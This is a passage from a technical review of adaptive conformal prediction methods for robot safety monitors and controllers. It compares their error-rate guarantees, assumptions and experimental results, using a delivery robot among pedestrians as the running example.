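Drawing conclusions about coverage from the loss requires two further assumptions. Given the past, the level that would just have covered each outcome must have a probability density that never falls below some positive minimum. Coverage must also change smoothly with the level. These conditions are plausible for many forecasts but exclude an adversary who places the pedestrian just outside the disc. DtACI also loses ACI's exact long-run error rate unless two of its tuning parameters shrink to zero over time,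 and shrinking them makes it slower to adapt. Gibbs and Candès recommend keeping them constant and report that the resulting bias was too small to matter in their examples.

*Strongly adaptive online conformal prediction* (SAOCP) doesn't require choosing a window length in advance. It starts a new copy of a gradient method at every step and gives each copy a limited lifetime. In the simplest version, the lifetime is the largest power of two that divides the step number. For example, a copy that starts at step 511 lasts one step, and one that starts at step 512 lasts 512 steps. At any step, some active copies therefore use only recent data, and the number of active copies grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

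*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* proves that SAOCP's regret in every window of k steps is at most

15D √(k(log T + 1)),

for all values of k at once. Over k steps, the regret can never exceed 0.99Dk, so in a run of a million steps the bound says nothing about windows shorter than about 3,400 steps, or a little over three deliveries.

At a 1 per cent target, SAOCP's regret bound remains weak for much longer windows. A monitor whose disc always has the maximum radius D would keep the robot at a standstill, but it would make no errors and its regret would be at most 0.01D per step. SAOCP's bound falls below 0.01D per step only after about 42 million steps, or 42,000 deliveries.

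SAOCP guarantees coverage over every window only under assumptions about the score distributions. In the best case, the bound on the coverage error for a window of k steps is then about 1/k^(1/4), plus a term for how much the correct radius changes during the window. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an accuracy of one percentage point would take 100 million steps.

These methods perform much better in practice than their bounds suggest. The SAOCP paper includes a test on 4,227 daily time series, with a target error rate of 10 per cent, or 2 errors in every 20 steps. In the 20-step window of each series where coverage was furthest from the target, SAOCP made an average of about 6 errors with one of the forecasting models, compared with about 8 for an early version of DtACI and 11 for ordinary conformal prediction.

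Jun and Ohn try another way to speed up adaptation. Most online methods keep old forecast errors even after updating the forecasting model. Jun and Ohn recompute them with the latest model, which made prediction intervals up to about 30 per cent narrower in their tests. Their guarantee still covers only the long-run error rate.

The simple ceiling on ACI's level gives a safety engineer a stronger guarantee over short windows than DtACI or SAOCP, because it limits errors to 13 per delivery. The other two methods have no comparable limit without further assumptions. Their main advantage over the ceiling is that they are designed to keep the discs from becoming unnecessarily large.

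### Guarantees for subgroups

The average error rate can also be acceptable while the rate in some situations, such as at crossings or in the rain, is high. If the situations don't overlap, the engineer can run a separate copy of ACI for each, and each copy controls its own error rate. This doesn't work directly when they overlap, because a rainy step at a crossing would have two different radii, one from each copy.

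*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) handles overlapping groups with an algorithm called *multivalid prediction* (MVP). The algorithm divides the possible radii into narrow ranges and records coverage for every combination of range and group. It uses these records to choose the next radius, so that coverage approaches the target in every combination. This rules out the cycle of 99 full discs and one empty one, because the steps with a full disc would have 100 per cent coverage rather than 99.

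For a combination of range and group that has occurred n times, the coverage error is at most about 1/√n, apart from constants and logarithms. An accuracy of one percentage point therefore takes about 10,000 steps in each combination, which is at least 400,000 steps for 40 ranges and a single group. The adversary may react to all earlier steps but must choose a distribution of scores before the algorithm picks its radius. Ramalingam and colleagues add that Bastani and colleagues, like others in this field, assume that the scores are not too concentrated.

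MVP controls the error rate for each radius and group, but not when the errors occur. A radius could produce no errors on 9,900 occasions and then 100 in a row. In simulations from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, MVP did slightly better than DtACI in a stable environment, but it failed to follow either gradual or sudden shifts because it gives old data too much weight.

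Ramalingam and colleagues propose a simpler method for overlapping groups. Each group has its own number, and the radius is the sum of the numbers for the groups that apply. An error raises each of those numbers, and a success lowers them. As in ACI, the difference between a group's actual and target error counts equals the change in its number divided by the step size, so the error rate stays close to its target as long as the numbers stay small.

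The numbers provably grow no faster than √T. For a million steps, ten groups and a step size equal to the largest possible score, the errors in any group can exceed 1 per cent of its steps by at most 3,432. This bound is uninformative for groups with fewer than about 3,500 steps, and a group needs about 343,000 steps before its error rate is guaranteed to be below 2 per cent. That step size is impractical for the robot, since a single error would widen a disc by almost 5 metres. With a step size of 5 centimetres, the limit rises to about 14,400 excess errors.

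In their experiments with stock prices, aircraft wings and census data, which used a target error rate of 10 per cent, the numbers stayed small and coverage approached the target faster than with MVP. They suspect that a much better limit holds when each step either belongs to a group or doesn't, but they haven't been able to prove it.

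## Controllers that adjust their own caution

ACI enlarges the monitor's disc after every forecast error, including errors that don't matter. If a pedestrian 30 metres away turns round unexpectedly, the disc grows and may soon stop the robot, although she was never in its way. Several research groups have therefore applied ACI's update to the robot's behaviour instead, adjusting the weight a planner gives to keeping its distance, the margin in a safety constraint, or the rule for handing over to a backup controller. Their proofs closely resemble ACI's. The safety these guarantees provide depends mainly on which event a method counts and on whether the robot always has a safe action.

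### Adjusting decisions directly

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, don't require a prediction set at all. In their method, a single number λ sets how cautiously the robot acts, with low values giving cautious decisions and high values bold ones. After each step, the robot observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, which the engineer has defined, and updates λ:

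λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η(α − ℓ_t).

For the delivery robot, the loss could be 1 at any step where the robot comes within half a metre of someone and 0 at every other step. The algorithm then counts these violations rather than forecast errors. As in ACI, each violation makes the robot much more cautious, and each step without one makes it slightly less cautious.

Adding up the updates, as in the proof for ACI, gives the total loss over t steps:

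ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_t = αt + (λ_1 − λ_(t+1))/η.

The total can exceed its target only if λ falls, so the proof needs a lower limit for λ. ACI has one automatically, because a disc that covers everything can't miss. A robot's most cautious action may still go wrong, so Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the decisions are *eventually safe*. This means there is a setting λ_safe such that whenever λ stays at or below it for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most α, whatever the data.

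Suppose λ fell below λ_safe − Kη for the first time. One step lowers it by less than η, so it was already below λ_safe at each of the previous K steps. The average loss over those steps was at most α, so λ can't have fallen over the K steps as a whole. It must therefore have been below λ_safe − Kη when they began, which contradicts the assumption that this was the first time. So λ never falls that low, and after K or more steps

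ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_t ≤ αt + (λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K.

If the safe setting works immediately, K is 1. If the engineer also starts λ at λ_safe − η, the last two terms cancel, and the total loss never exceeds αt. At a target of 1 per cent, the robot then has no violation in its first 99 steps, at most one in its first 199, and so on. ACI has the same limit if its level starts at −γ.

The bound depends on the safe action. The robot uses its safe setting for about the first 100 steps, and if violations were possible there, λ could keep falling and the bound would fail. Stopping is the delivery robot's obvious safe action, but violations could still occur because a pedestrian can walk up to a stationary robot. The engineer could count only violations that occur while the robot is moving. Standing still would then be safe, but K would be 1 only if the robot could stop within one step.

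Suppose the robot needs three steps to stop, and each step may be a violation. For the average over K steps to be at most 1 per cent, K must be 300. The theorem then allows 299 violations beyond the target. Counting directly gives a limit of three, because λ stops falling once the robot has stopped.

Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe decision may not exist and that the engineer must know the application to find one. This qualifies the claim in their abstract of low risk "without any assumptions on the world model whatsoever".

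They also describe a version for recorded data. If the cases are exchangeable and bolder settings never reduce the loss, the engineer picks the highest λ whose average loss over n recorded cases is at most α − (1−α)/n. With 999 deliveries and a target of 1 per cent, this is the boldest setting that would have led to at most nine violations. The expected loss on the next delivery is then at most 1 per cent. To use this version, the engineer must know what would have happened at other settings, which replaying the deliveries can't always show.

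### Average distance and collisions

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the online version on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains aerial videos of a university campus. A simulated robot had to cross a busy area among the recorded pedestrians. Its planner weighed progress towards the goal against distance from the nearest predicted pedestrian. The parameter λ set the weight on that distance, so a higher λ meant more caution in this experiment. The loss was the negative distance to the nearest person, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres.

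| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Collision | Smallest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pedestrians | – | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| ACI | 0 | 27.2 s | Yes | 0.08 m | 5.2 m |
| ACI | 0.01 | 26.7 s | Yes | 0.80 m | 4.6 m |
| ACI | 0.1 | 24.7 s | Yes | 0.79 m | 4.8 m |
| Adjusts λ | 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Adjusts λ | 100 | 17.4 s | No | 1.14 m | 3.8 m |
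| Adjusts λ | 500 | 17.3 s | No | 1.12 m | 4.0 m |
| Adjusts λ | 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 1.27 m | 3.6 m |
| Always very cautious | – | Never arrived | No | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

All nine runs met the target of 2 metres on average, including the five with a collision. Even the planner that ignored pedestrians averaged 4.1 metres. The quantity in the theorem therefore can't explain why some runs were safe and others weren't. Lekeufack and colleagues attribute the collision at the lowest step size to slow adaptation, since λ has to rise quickly enough when someone comes close.

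The new method, which adjusts λ, was clearly faster than ACI. It reacted only to people near the robot's path, while the ACI robot often stopped because of a wrong forecast about someone far away. ACI also led to collisions at all three step sizes. Lekeufack and colleagues attribute these to prediction sets that sometimes grew too late and sometimes grew so large that the robot stood still and pedestrians ran into it. Recorded pedestrians can't step aside, so the second kind of collision may be rarer on a real street. The experiment used only one scene, one starting point and one goal, so it gives little evidence of how often either method would cause a collision.

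An average is a better measure in the paper's factory example, where a robot picks items off a conveyor belt and λ sets the belt's speed. A missed item costs about the same whenever it happens, so the factory's owner cares mostly about the total. The target was to fail on at most 5 per cent of items. In 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps each, the average failure rate stayed within the target, and the method performed as well as a controller that knew the true failure rates.

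### Correct constraints on average

Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies*, apply the same update to a *control barrier function*, a function of the robot's and the pedestrian's positions that is at least zero in safe states. The robot stays safe if its controls always keep the function from falling too fast as it approaches zero. How fast it falls also depends on the pedestrian's movement, which the robot can only predict.

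Huriot and Sibai add λ to the predicted constraint, so that a low λ makes it stricter. At regular intervals, the robot observes where the pedestrians went. The loss is the largest amount by which the constraint the robot used was looser than the true one, rescaled to lie between −½ and ½. A negative loss means the constraint was stricter than necessary.

They prove that a safe setting of λ exists if the forecast errors are bounded and the robot can always find a control that satisfies the constraint. The average loss then has the same kind of upper limit as in Conformal Decision Theory. They state explicitly that the method doesn't guarantee collision avoidance, and their results in one scene from the drone dataset illustrate why:

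| Target for the average loss | Measured average loss | Frames in collision | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.395 | 0 | 19.2 s |
| −0.2 | −0.187 | 0 | 19.2 s |
| 0 | 0.008 | 4 | 19.2 s |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0 | 18.6 s |
| 0.4 | 0.401 | 18 | 14.6 s |
| No adjustment of λ | – | 14 | 13.9 s |

The average loss was always within 0.014 of its target, but the number of video frames with a collision ranged from 0 to 18. A target of 0 led to four such frames, while the looser target of 0.2 led to none.

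The robot also collided in 13 frames when it had perfect forecasts and didn't adjust λ. Huriot and Sibai explain that their program calculates a safe velocity, which the robot reaches only after a delay, so no guarantee about forecast errors could have prevented these collisions. In another scene, step sizes above 1 tightened the constraint so much that at some moments no control satisfied it, and the theorem no longer applied.

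The same gap exists for the delivery robot. An error rate of 1 per cent limits violations to 1 per cent of steps only if every violation involves a forecast error. This requires the robot always to have a safe action when the forecast is correct, and to carry it out in time. The violation rate may be far below 1 per cent, because most forecast errors concern people who aren't in the robot's way, but the theorem doesn't show this.

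### Planning several steps ahead

The delivery robot's monitor looks only one step ahead. A faster robot has to plan further ahead because it needs time to brake or turn. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) use ACI to draw prediction sets for several future steps, and a predictive controller plans a path around them. A forecast for ten steps ahead can't be scored until ten steps later, so the algorithm has to learn from delayed observations. Dixit and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a drone avoiding a flying frisbee.

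Controlling the error rate separately for each future step gives only a weak limit for whole plans. If a plan covers ten steps and the forecasts for each step are wrong 1 per cent of the time, up to 10 per cent of plans can contain an error, because the errors may all fall in different plans. To limit this to 1 per cent of plans, the engineer could aim for an error rate of 0.1 per cent at each step, or she could control the error rate for whole plans directly, counting a plan as an error if any of its forecasts is wrong.

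Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, count errors over whole plans, whereas they describe the guarantee of Dixit and colleagues as covering only one step. Their method controls a quadcopter with a neural network that learns during the flight how wind and drag affect the aircraft. The planner has to allow for disturbances, which are pushes that the network doesn't predict, and the method adjusts how large a disturbance the planner allows for.

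The quadcopter measures its position and velocity but not its acceleration, so it can't observe the disturbance directly. At the end of each planning period, the algorithm compares the actual change in the quadcopter's state with the change the model predicted, for every pair of times in the period, and uses the largest difference as the score.

A plan's score is available only when the plan ends, and by then the quadcopter has made several newer plans. So for ten-step plans, the algorithm rotates through ten thresholds. It uses the version of ACI that adjusts the threshold directly, raising or lowering each threshold according to the scores of the plans that used it.

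The score measures the total effect of the disturbance over a period, but the planner needs a limit on its strength at any moment. A strong gust could have little total effect if it were short enough. Cherenson and Panagou rule this out by assuming that the disturbance can't change faster than some rate L. If it peaks at d, it takes at least d/L seconds to build up or die away, so its total effect is at least d²/(2L). A threshold q on the total effect therefore limits the peak to √(2Lq). They use a slightly different formula if the planning period is too short for the disturbance to die away.

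They prove that, in the long run, the quadcopter stays safe throughout the next planning period with an average probability of at least 1−α. The proof assumes that the planner can always find a safe plan for the current limit on the disturbance, which replaces the assumption of a safe action in Conformal Decision Theory. Counting whole plans also makes bursts of errors harder to exclude, because each of the ten thresholds can exceed its target number of errors separately. The limit on the total excess is therefore ten times as large as for a single threshold.

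In the simulation, the quadcopter had five seconds to fly past three obstacles in changing wind, with a target error rate of 10 per cent. The disturbance stayed within its limit 98.8 per cent of the time, and the quadcopter passed through a narrow gap between two obstacles. A comparison method that estimated the disturbance differently was correct only half the time, and the quadcopter crashed. When Cherenson and Panagou stopped the network from learning during the flight, the disturbance stayed within its limit 94 per cent of the time, but the planner needed so much room that the quadcopter couldn't get through the gap.

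This flight is a useful demonstration but a weak test of a long-run error rate. At 20 steps per second, each of the ten thresholds received only about nine updates. The simulated wind force also included random noise, which can jump from one moment to the next, so the simulation didn't strictly satisfy the assumption of gradual change.

### Switching to a backup controller

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) study an arrangement much like the delivery robot's, in which a task policy normally controls the vehicle and a backup policy takes over when the task policy's next action looks unsafe. They call their method Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi).

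A neural network estimates a safety value from camera images, and this estimate determines whether an action looks unsafe. If the network were perfect, a positive value would mean that the backup policy could keep the vehicle safe from then on. The usual filter lets the task policy act if the estimated value after its action is above a fixed threshold. This filter works badly in unfamiliar situations, where the network makes larger errors.

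ACoFi adjusts the threshold. After each step, it uses the new image to calculate a revised value and records a score, which is the amount by which the earlier estimate was too high, or zero if it was too low. The (1−α_t) quantile of past scores becomes the safety margin, and the task policy may act only if its estimated value exceeds this margin by a small allowance. A step counts as an error if the estimate was too high by more than the margin, and the level α_t then changes as in ACI. In the long run, at most a fraction α of steps are errors.

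These are errors in the learned safety value, not collisions. The same network produces both the estimate and the revised value. If it never learned to recognise glass doors, both values may be high as the vehicle drives into one, so a vehicle could hit glass doors regularly and still have an error rate of zero. Huriot and colleagues call the result a "soft safety guarantee" and note that it doesn't certify the backup policy. Their experiments also measure safety by the learned value and don't report collisions.

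A corollary to their theorem correctly limits the task policy's violations of the learned safety constraint to a fraction α of all steps. It also concludes that at least 1−α of the steps on which the task policy acts satisfy the constraint, but this doesn't follow, because the violations may be concentrated on those steps. If the task policy acts on a fraction f of all steps, its violation rate on those steps can reach α/f. With α at 0.1 and the task policy acting half the time, up to 20 per cent of its steps could violate the constraint.

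Errors are likely to be somewhat concentrated in the steps where the task policy acts, because the backup policy acts whenever the margin is infinite, and no error is possible then. In one experiment with α at 0.1, the backup policy acted on 463 of 1,000 steps, so a limit of 10 per cent over all steps became a limit of 18.6 per cent over the steps where the task policy acted.

ACoFi also lacks ACI's safeguard of forcing an error when the level rises above 1, which brings the level back down. ACoFi instead uses a margin of zero, which produces an error only if the estimate was too high. If the network underestimates safety for a long time, nothing stops the level from rising. With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, which Huriot and colleagues used in their first experiment, 1,000 steps without an error would raise the level from 0.2 to 10.2. It could then take 255 consecutive errors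 to bring the level back to zero, compared with about 25 if the level were capped at 1.

In the first experiment, a simulated car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. Under the training conditions, the car took an average of 1.2 unsafe steps in a run of about 600 with the fixed threshold and none with ACoFi. When random disturbances affected the speed, the steering or both, it took 3.4 to 4.8 unsafe steps with the fixed threshold and 1.7 to 2.4 with ACoFi. The backup policy acted on 10 to 18 steps per run with the fixed threshold and 22 to 26 with ACoFi. The target error rate of 0.2 would have allowed about 120 errors per run, so the theorem doesn't explain why there were so few unsafe steps.

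The second experiment used CarGoal, a harder benchmark with fixed and movable obstacles. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| | Unsafe steps | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With α at 0.1, the car took a seventh as many unsafe steps with ACoFi as with the fixed threshold, but it reached about 30 per cent fewer goals. With α at 0.4, ACoFi did better than the fixed threshold on all three measures. This suggests that ACoFi chose better moments to switch, since it used the backup policy slightly less often. However, the number of goals varied irregularly with α, so small differences may be due to chance. The task policy alone reached 5.92 goals, so using any filter reduced the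 number of goals by much more than these differences.

### Counting severe failures more heavily

ACI responds the same way whether a pedestrian ends up a centimetre outside the disc or directly in front of the robot. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call this "severity-blindness" and worry that a few severe violations could drive a system out of control before ACI has adapted.

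In their method, a severity c_t between 0 and 1 measures how badly the system breaks its constraint at step t, with 0 meaning no violation. A weight w determines how much severity matters. The update becomes

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − L_t), where L_t = err_t(1 + w c_t).

When w is zero, this is ordinary ACI. A positive w makes an error that leads to a severe violation lower the level much further than a harmless error does.

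The controller learns to predict how far the system will be from breaking its constraint, and it chooses only actions for which this predicted distance is at least as large as the current margin for error. If a violation still occurs, the prediction was wrong by more than the margin, so every violation involves an error. The average of L_t converges to α, as the average error does in ACI. Wu and colleagues derive two long-run limits from this:

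- At most a fraction α of steps are violations.
- The average severity over all steps is at most α/w.

For a target of 0.01 and a weight of 100, the average severity is at most 0.0001, or the equivalent of one violation of maximum severity in 10,000 steps. A slightly tighter form of the second limit is α/(1+w), because a violation of severity c adds 1 + wc, which is at least (1+w)c, to the total.

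Both limits hold only if the controller can find an allowed action at every step, even at the maximum margin. Wu and colleagues argue that an emergency action such as braking or hovering ensures this in practice. For the delivery robot, this argument fails if a pedestrian walks into the robot after it has stopped.

A large weight can also stop a system for a long time. Suppose the delivery robot uses a γ of 0.005, a target of 0.01 and a weight of 100. One violation of the worst kind lowers its level from 0.01 to about −0.495. The level then rises by 0.00005 per step, so the disc covers everything for about 9,900 steps, or almost ten deliveries. An engineer may want the robot to stop after a serious accident, but she might prefer to set the length of the stop herself.

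Wu and colleagues tested their method on four simulated systems in which better task performance pushed the system towards a violation. At a target of 0.1, it had fewer and less severe violations than ACI on all four, though its task performance was slightly worse. But this is partly because its target is effectively stricter. They show that for a target of α, its long-run error rate is α/(1 + wc̄), where c̄ is the average severity per error. If w is 100 and c̄ is 0.01, the error rate is half that of ACI with the same α, which an engineer could also achieve by halving ACI's target.

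Their results for a simulated car on a hill, all from one random seed, allow such a comparison. Lower is better in every column.

| | Target α | Task cost | Average severity | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 0.1 | −0.00206 | 0.00376 | 5.98% |
| Cost-aware ACI | 0.5 | −0.00202 | 0.00410 | 4.85% |
| ACI | 0.01 | −0.00194 | 0.00023 | 0.89% |
| Cost-aware ACI | 0.1 | −0.00191 | 0.00079 | 1.53% |

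ACI with a target of 0.01 did better on all three measures than the cost-aware version with a target of 0.1. The cost-aware version with a target of 0.5 had fewer violations than ACI with a target of 0.1, but a higher average severity, even though it is meant to reduce severity. The objection to ACI is reasonable, but these results don't show that weighting errors by severity works better than choosing a lower target.

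Wu and colleagues also derive a regret bound. They argue that such bounds rule out useless strategies that alternate between too much caution and too little, but theirs does not, because it also applies when w is zero. The method is then ordinary ACI, which an adversary can force into a cycle of 99 full sets and one empty one.

### Long-run averages described as probabilities

None of the theorems in these papers limits the chance of an error at a particular step, although some of the accompanying explanations suggest otherwise. Wu and colleagues correctly describe their theorems as limits on long-run averages, but they also write, without qualification, that the margin provides a "robust lower bound" on how far the next state is from a violation. Their theorems allow this bound to fail on a fraction α of steps, possibly many in a row.

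Huriot and colleagues interpret a level above 1 as a sign that the network's next estimate will be accurate "with high probability". Such a level only shows that there have been few errors so far. If the environment has just changed, the next estimate could be wrong with probability 1. The paper also contrasts the "probabilistic guarantees" of ACI with the deterministic ones of Conformal Decision Theory, but ACI's bound is deterministic too.

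Cherenson and Panagou use probabilities in their theorem but state clearly that it concerns the average over all steps. With a target failure rate of 10 per cent, the quadcopter could be certain to stay safe for nine hours and certain to fail throughout the tenth, and its average probability of staying safe would still be 90 per cent. Lekeufack and colleagues and Huriot and Sibai also present their results as limits on averages.

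Abstracts are sometimes less precise. Dixit and colleagues promise prediction sets "with probabilistic coverage", which could mean a probability at each step or an average over time. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines a planner for whole routes with a second planner that uses adaptive conformal prediction to react to nearby obstacles. Its abstract mentions "distribution-free safety guarantees" only for the first planner.

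## Whether one algorithm can give both guarantees

In a stable environment, ACI with a constant step size keeps moving the disc's radius around the right value. Ordinary conformal prediction sets the radius from all past scores, and the radius settles, but this method offers no protection if the environment changes. For example, if the target error rate is 10 per cent and each score is higher than all the earlier ones, ordinary conformal prediction is wrong every time from the tenth step on.

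Gui and colleagues ask whether one algorithm can keep the long-run error rate near its target on every sequence and, if the data are i.i.d., also keep each set's coverage near its target. The answer depends on how tightly the engineer wants to control the long-run rate.

### Measuring both goals

For the first goal, the algorithm must satisfy the following constraint on every sequence and for every T:

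|E/T − α| ≤ κT^(−r).

E is the number of errors in the first T steps, κ is a constant of at least ½, and r lies between 0 and 1. E may differ from αT by at most κT^(1−r). When r is 1, this limit is a fixed number of errors, as it is for constant-step ACI. When r is 0.5, the limit grows like √T. When r is 0, any sequence of errors satisfies the limit if κ is large enough.

For the second goal, let p_t be the chance of an error at step t, given everything the algorithm has observed so far. The cumulative coverage error is the expected value of

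|p_1 − α| + |p_2 − α| + … + |p_T − α|

when the data are i.i.d. Dividing this total by T gives the measure that Liang and colleagues use.

For ordinary conformal prediction with a score fixed in advance, the error probability follows a beta distribution, so its expected difference from the target at step t is at most 1/(2√(t+1)) + 1/t. The sum of these differences over T steps is therefore at most 3√T. With a target of 10 per cent, the sum is actually about 50 after 10,000 steps, an average of half a percentage point per step, and the average keeps falling. ACI with a constant step size of 0.005 is off by about 1.2 percentage points per step, however long it runs.

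### Why tight control makes the sets less accurate

Gui and colleagues prove that, under the constraint, the smallest cumulative coverage error an algorithm can guarantee is of order

T^max(1/2, r).

The constraint changes how fast the cumulative error grows only when r is above ½. Gui and colleagues call this a phase transition.

The √T comes from learning. An algorithm that has to estimate the distribution from past data can't do better, even without a constraint. The T^r comes from the constraint and would remain even if the algorithm knew the distribution exactly.

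If a method is perfectly calibrated, each set has an error probability of exactly 10 per cent given the past, so its errors behave like independent tosses of a biased coin. In 10,000 steps it makes 1,000 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000), or 30. The table compares this with the constraint for a κ of 0.5.

| r | Errors allowed in 10,000 steps | Chance that a perfectly calibrated method complies at step 10,000 |
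|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 685 to 1,315 | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 950 to 1,050 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 993 to 1,007 | 20% |
| 1 | Exactly 1,000 | 1.3% |

An algorithm that must meet an r of 0.7 therefore can't always use the right set. It sometimes has to use a set that is too large, to prevent an error, or too small, to cause one.

For example, if the algorithm's running total of errors must stay within five of the target, its number of errors over any block of 10,000 steps can differ from 1,000 by at most 10, the distance between the two limits. The perfectly calibrated method's number differs from 1,000 by 24 on average. So the two methods must disagree on at least 14 steps per block on average, with one making an error and the other not. The same holds for every later block, so the number of disagreements grows in proportion to T.

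When r is between ½ and 1, the limit grows with T, so the blocks must be longer for the fluctuations in the coin tosses to exceed it. Their length grows like T^(2−2r), which leaves about T^(2r−1) blocks with about T^(1−r) disagreements in each, or about T^r in total. Gui and colleagues also prove that if the scores have a continuous distribution, the expected number of disagreements with the closest perfectly calibrated method equals the cumulative coverage error. The lower limit on disagreements is therefore also a lower limit on the coverage error.

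### Stepping in only at the limit

Gui and colleagues reach the best possible rate with a simple method called *truncated split conformal prediction*. It uses the ordinary conformal set unless the next outcome could break the constraint. It outputs a full set if another error would push the error count above the upper limit, and an empty set if another success would leave the count below the lower limit. With an r of 0.7 and a κ of 0.5, for example, the algorithm outputs a full set at step 10,000 if it has made 1,007 errors by then, and an empty set if it has made 992. Because κ is at least ½, the two cases never occur together, and the constraint holds on every sequence.

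The method stays accurate because these interventions have only limited effects on other outcomes. Switching one outcome in the original sequence between error and success changes at most two outcomes in the truncated sequence. Truncation therefore at most doubles the number of disagreements between ordinary conformal prediction and a perfectly calibrated method, apart from those added by truncating the perfectly calibrated method itself. When r is below ½, the number added stays bounded however long the algorithm runs, because the limit grows faster than the random fluctuations.

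At the other extreme, with an r of 1 and a κ of 0.5, the sets barely depend on the forecasts. In every ten steps, eight get a full set and one gets the ordinary set. The remaining step gets a full or an empty set, whichever brings the number of errors to exactly one. This is almost the same as the useless cycle of full and empty sets in the earlier examples.

Gui and colleagues tested the method in 500 simulated runs of 250,000 steps each, with i.i.d. data and a target error rate of 10 per cent. By the end of a run, the error count of a perfectly calibrated method has a standard deviation of 150. With a κ of 0.5, the constraint allows a deviation of about 3,000 errors for an r of 0.3, but only 21 for an r of 0.7. Every run satisfied the constraint throughout. For an r of 0.3, truncation added almost nothing to the cumulative error of ordinary conformal prediction. For r values of 0.5 and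 0.7, the added error grew approximately like √T and T^0.7 respectively, consistent with the theory.

The method has a serious weakness when the environment changes, which the simulation didn't test. Suppose it runs for a million steps with an r of 0.5 and a κ of 0.5, and its error count is exactly on target. Conditions then change so that every new score is higher than all the old ones. The constraint allows 500 errors above the target, so the algorithm makes about 555 errors in a row before it draws a full set. ACI with a step size of 0.005 and a level of 0.1 would make at most 23 in a row.

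Ordinary conformal prediction also needs about 111,000 new scores before they make up a tenth of its data and its threshold adjusts to the change. Until then, the truncated method repeats a cycle of nine full sets and one error, and it meets the long-run guarantee only because the robot stands still most of the time.

### ACI with shrinking steps

An older way to combine the two goals is to let ACI's step size shrink. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, study the version that adjusts the radius directly, using a step size η_t that never increases. If no score exceeds B, then on every sequence

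|E/T − α| ≤ (B + η_1)/(η_T T).

The small final step size η_T weakens this bound because the algorithm needs many errors to widen the disc by a given amount. Angelopoulos and his co-authors used scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of t^(−0.6) in their experiments, which gives a bound of 5 percentage points after 10,000 steps and 0.8 after a million. With a constant step size of 0.05, the bound is 0.2 points after 10,000 steps.

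If the data are i.i.d. and the right radius is unique, the algorithm's radius converges to it when the step sizes meet two conditions. Their sum must be infinite, so that the algorithm can reach the right radius from any starting point. The sum of their squares must be finite, so that the random movements eventually die out. Steps that shrink like t^(−(1−r)) meet both conditions only if r is below ½, the same threshold as in the theorem of Gui and colleagues.

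With a constant step size, the algorithm never converges. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that even with i.i.d. data and a fixed forecasting model, coverage falls to 0 and rises to 1 infinitely often, because over an infinite time a long enough run of errors or successes is bound to occur. Such a run may take extremely long to occur, so the ordinary swings around the right radius matter much more in practice. For example, with a step size of 5 centimetres, a disc of 0.8 metres would need about 85 errors in a row to grow to 5 metres, and at a target error rate of 1 per cent, each of these errors would have a chance of at most 1 per cent.

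In two experiments, one on Australian electricity demand and one on shuffled photographs, the long-run error rates of constant and shrinking step sizes looked the same. The coverage of individual sets was much steadier with shrinking step sizes, but a constant step size kept the error rate closer to its target over windows of 1,000 steps. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the constant step size does this by overcorrecting. After a few chance errors, the algorithm produces a very wide set to guarantee a success. They consider this undesirable, and for i.i.d. data they are right, since the wide set contains no new information. An engineer who worries about sudden changes might still accept it, because the algorithm can't distinguish a chance run of errors from the start of a new situation.

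The engineer can also raise the step size again when she suspects a change. The long-run error rate still converges if such resets are rare enough and the step size doesn't shrink too fast.

Shrinking steps are less accurate than truncation under the same long-run constraint. As with a constant step size, the radius fluctuates around the right value by about √η_t. Gui and colleagues add up these fluctuations and get a cumulative coverage error of order T^((1+r)/2), which always grows faster than T^max(1/2, r). Their proof assumes the scores' density is neither zero nor infinite anywhere in their range. The table shows how much the average coverage error per step falls when T grows from 10,000 to a million.

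| r | Truncated split conformal prediction | ACI with shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | By a factor of 10 | By a factor of 5 |
| 0.5 | By a factor of 10 | By a factor of 3 |
| 0.7 | By a factor of 4 | By a factor of 2 |

In the simulations, ACI accumulated coverage error faster than the other method for all three values of r, even though Gui and colleagues started it at the correct threshold. Both methods used κ = 2.

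### A limit on one side only

A safety engineer needs only the upper limit on errors, and the lower limit is what makes the algorithm draw empty sets.

In an appendix, Gui and colleagues give the upper limit an exponent b and the lower limit a separate exponent d. The smallest achievable cumulative error is then of order T^max(1/2, min(b, d)), so the looser limit determines the rate. An engineer who wants only an upper limit can set d to 0 with a constant large enough that the lower limit never applies. The cumulative error then stays at order √T, even if the upper limit is a fixed number of errors.

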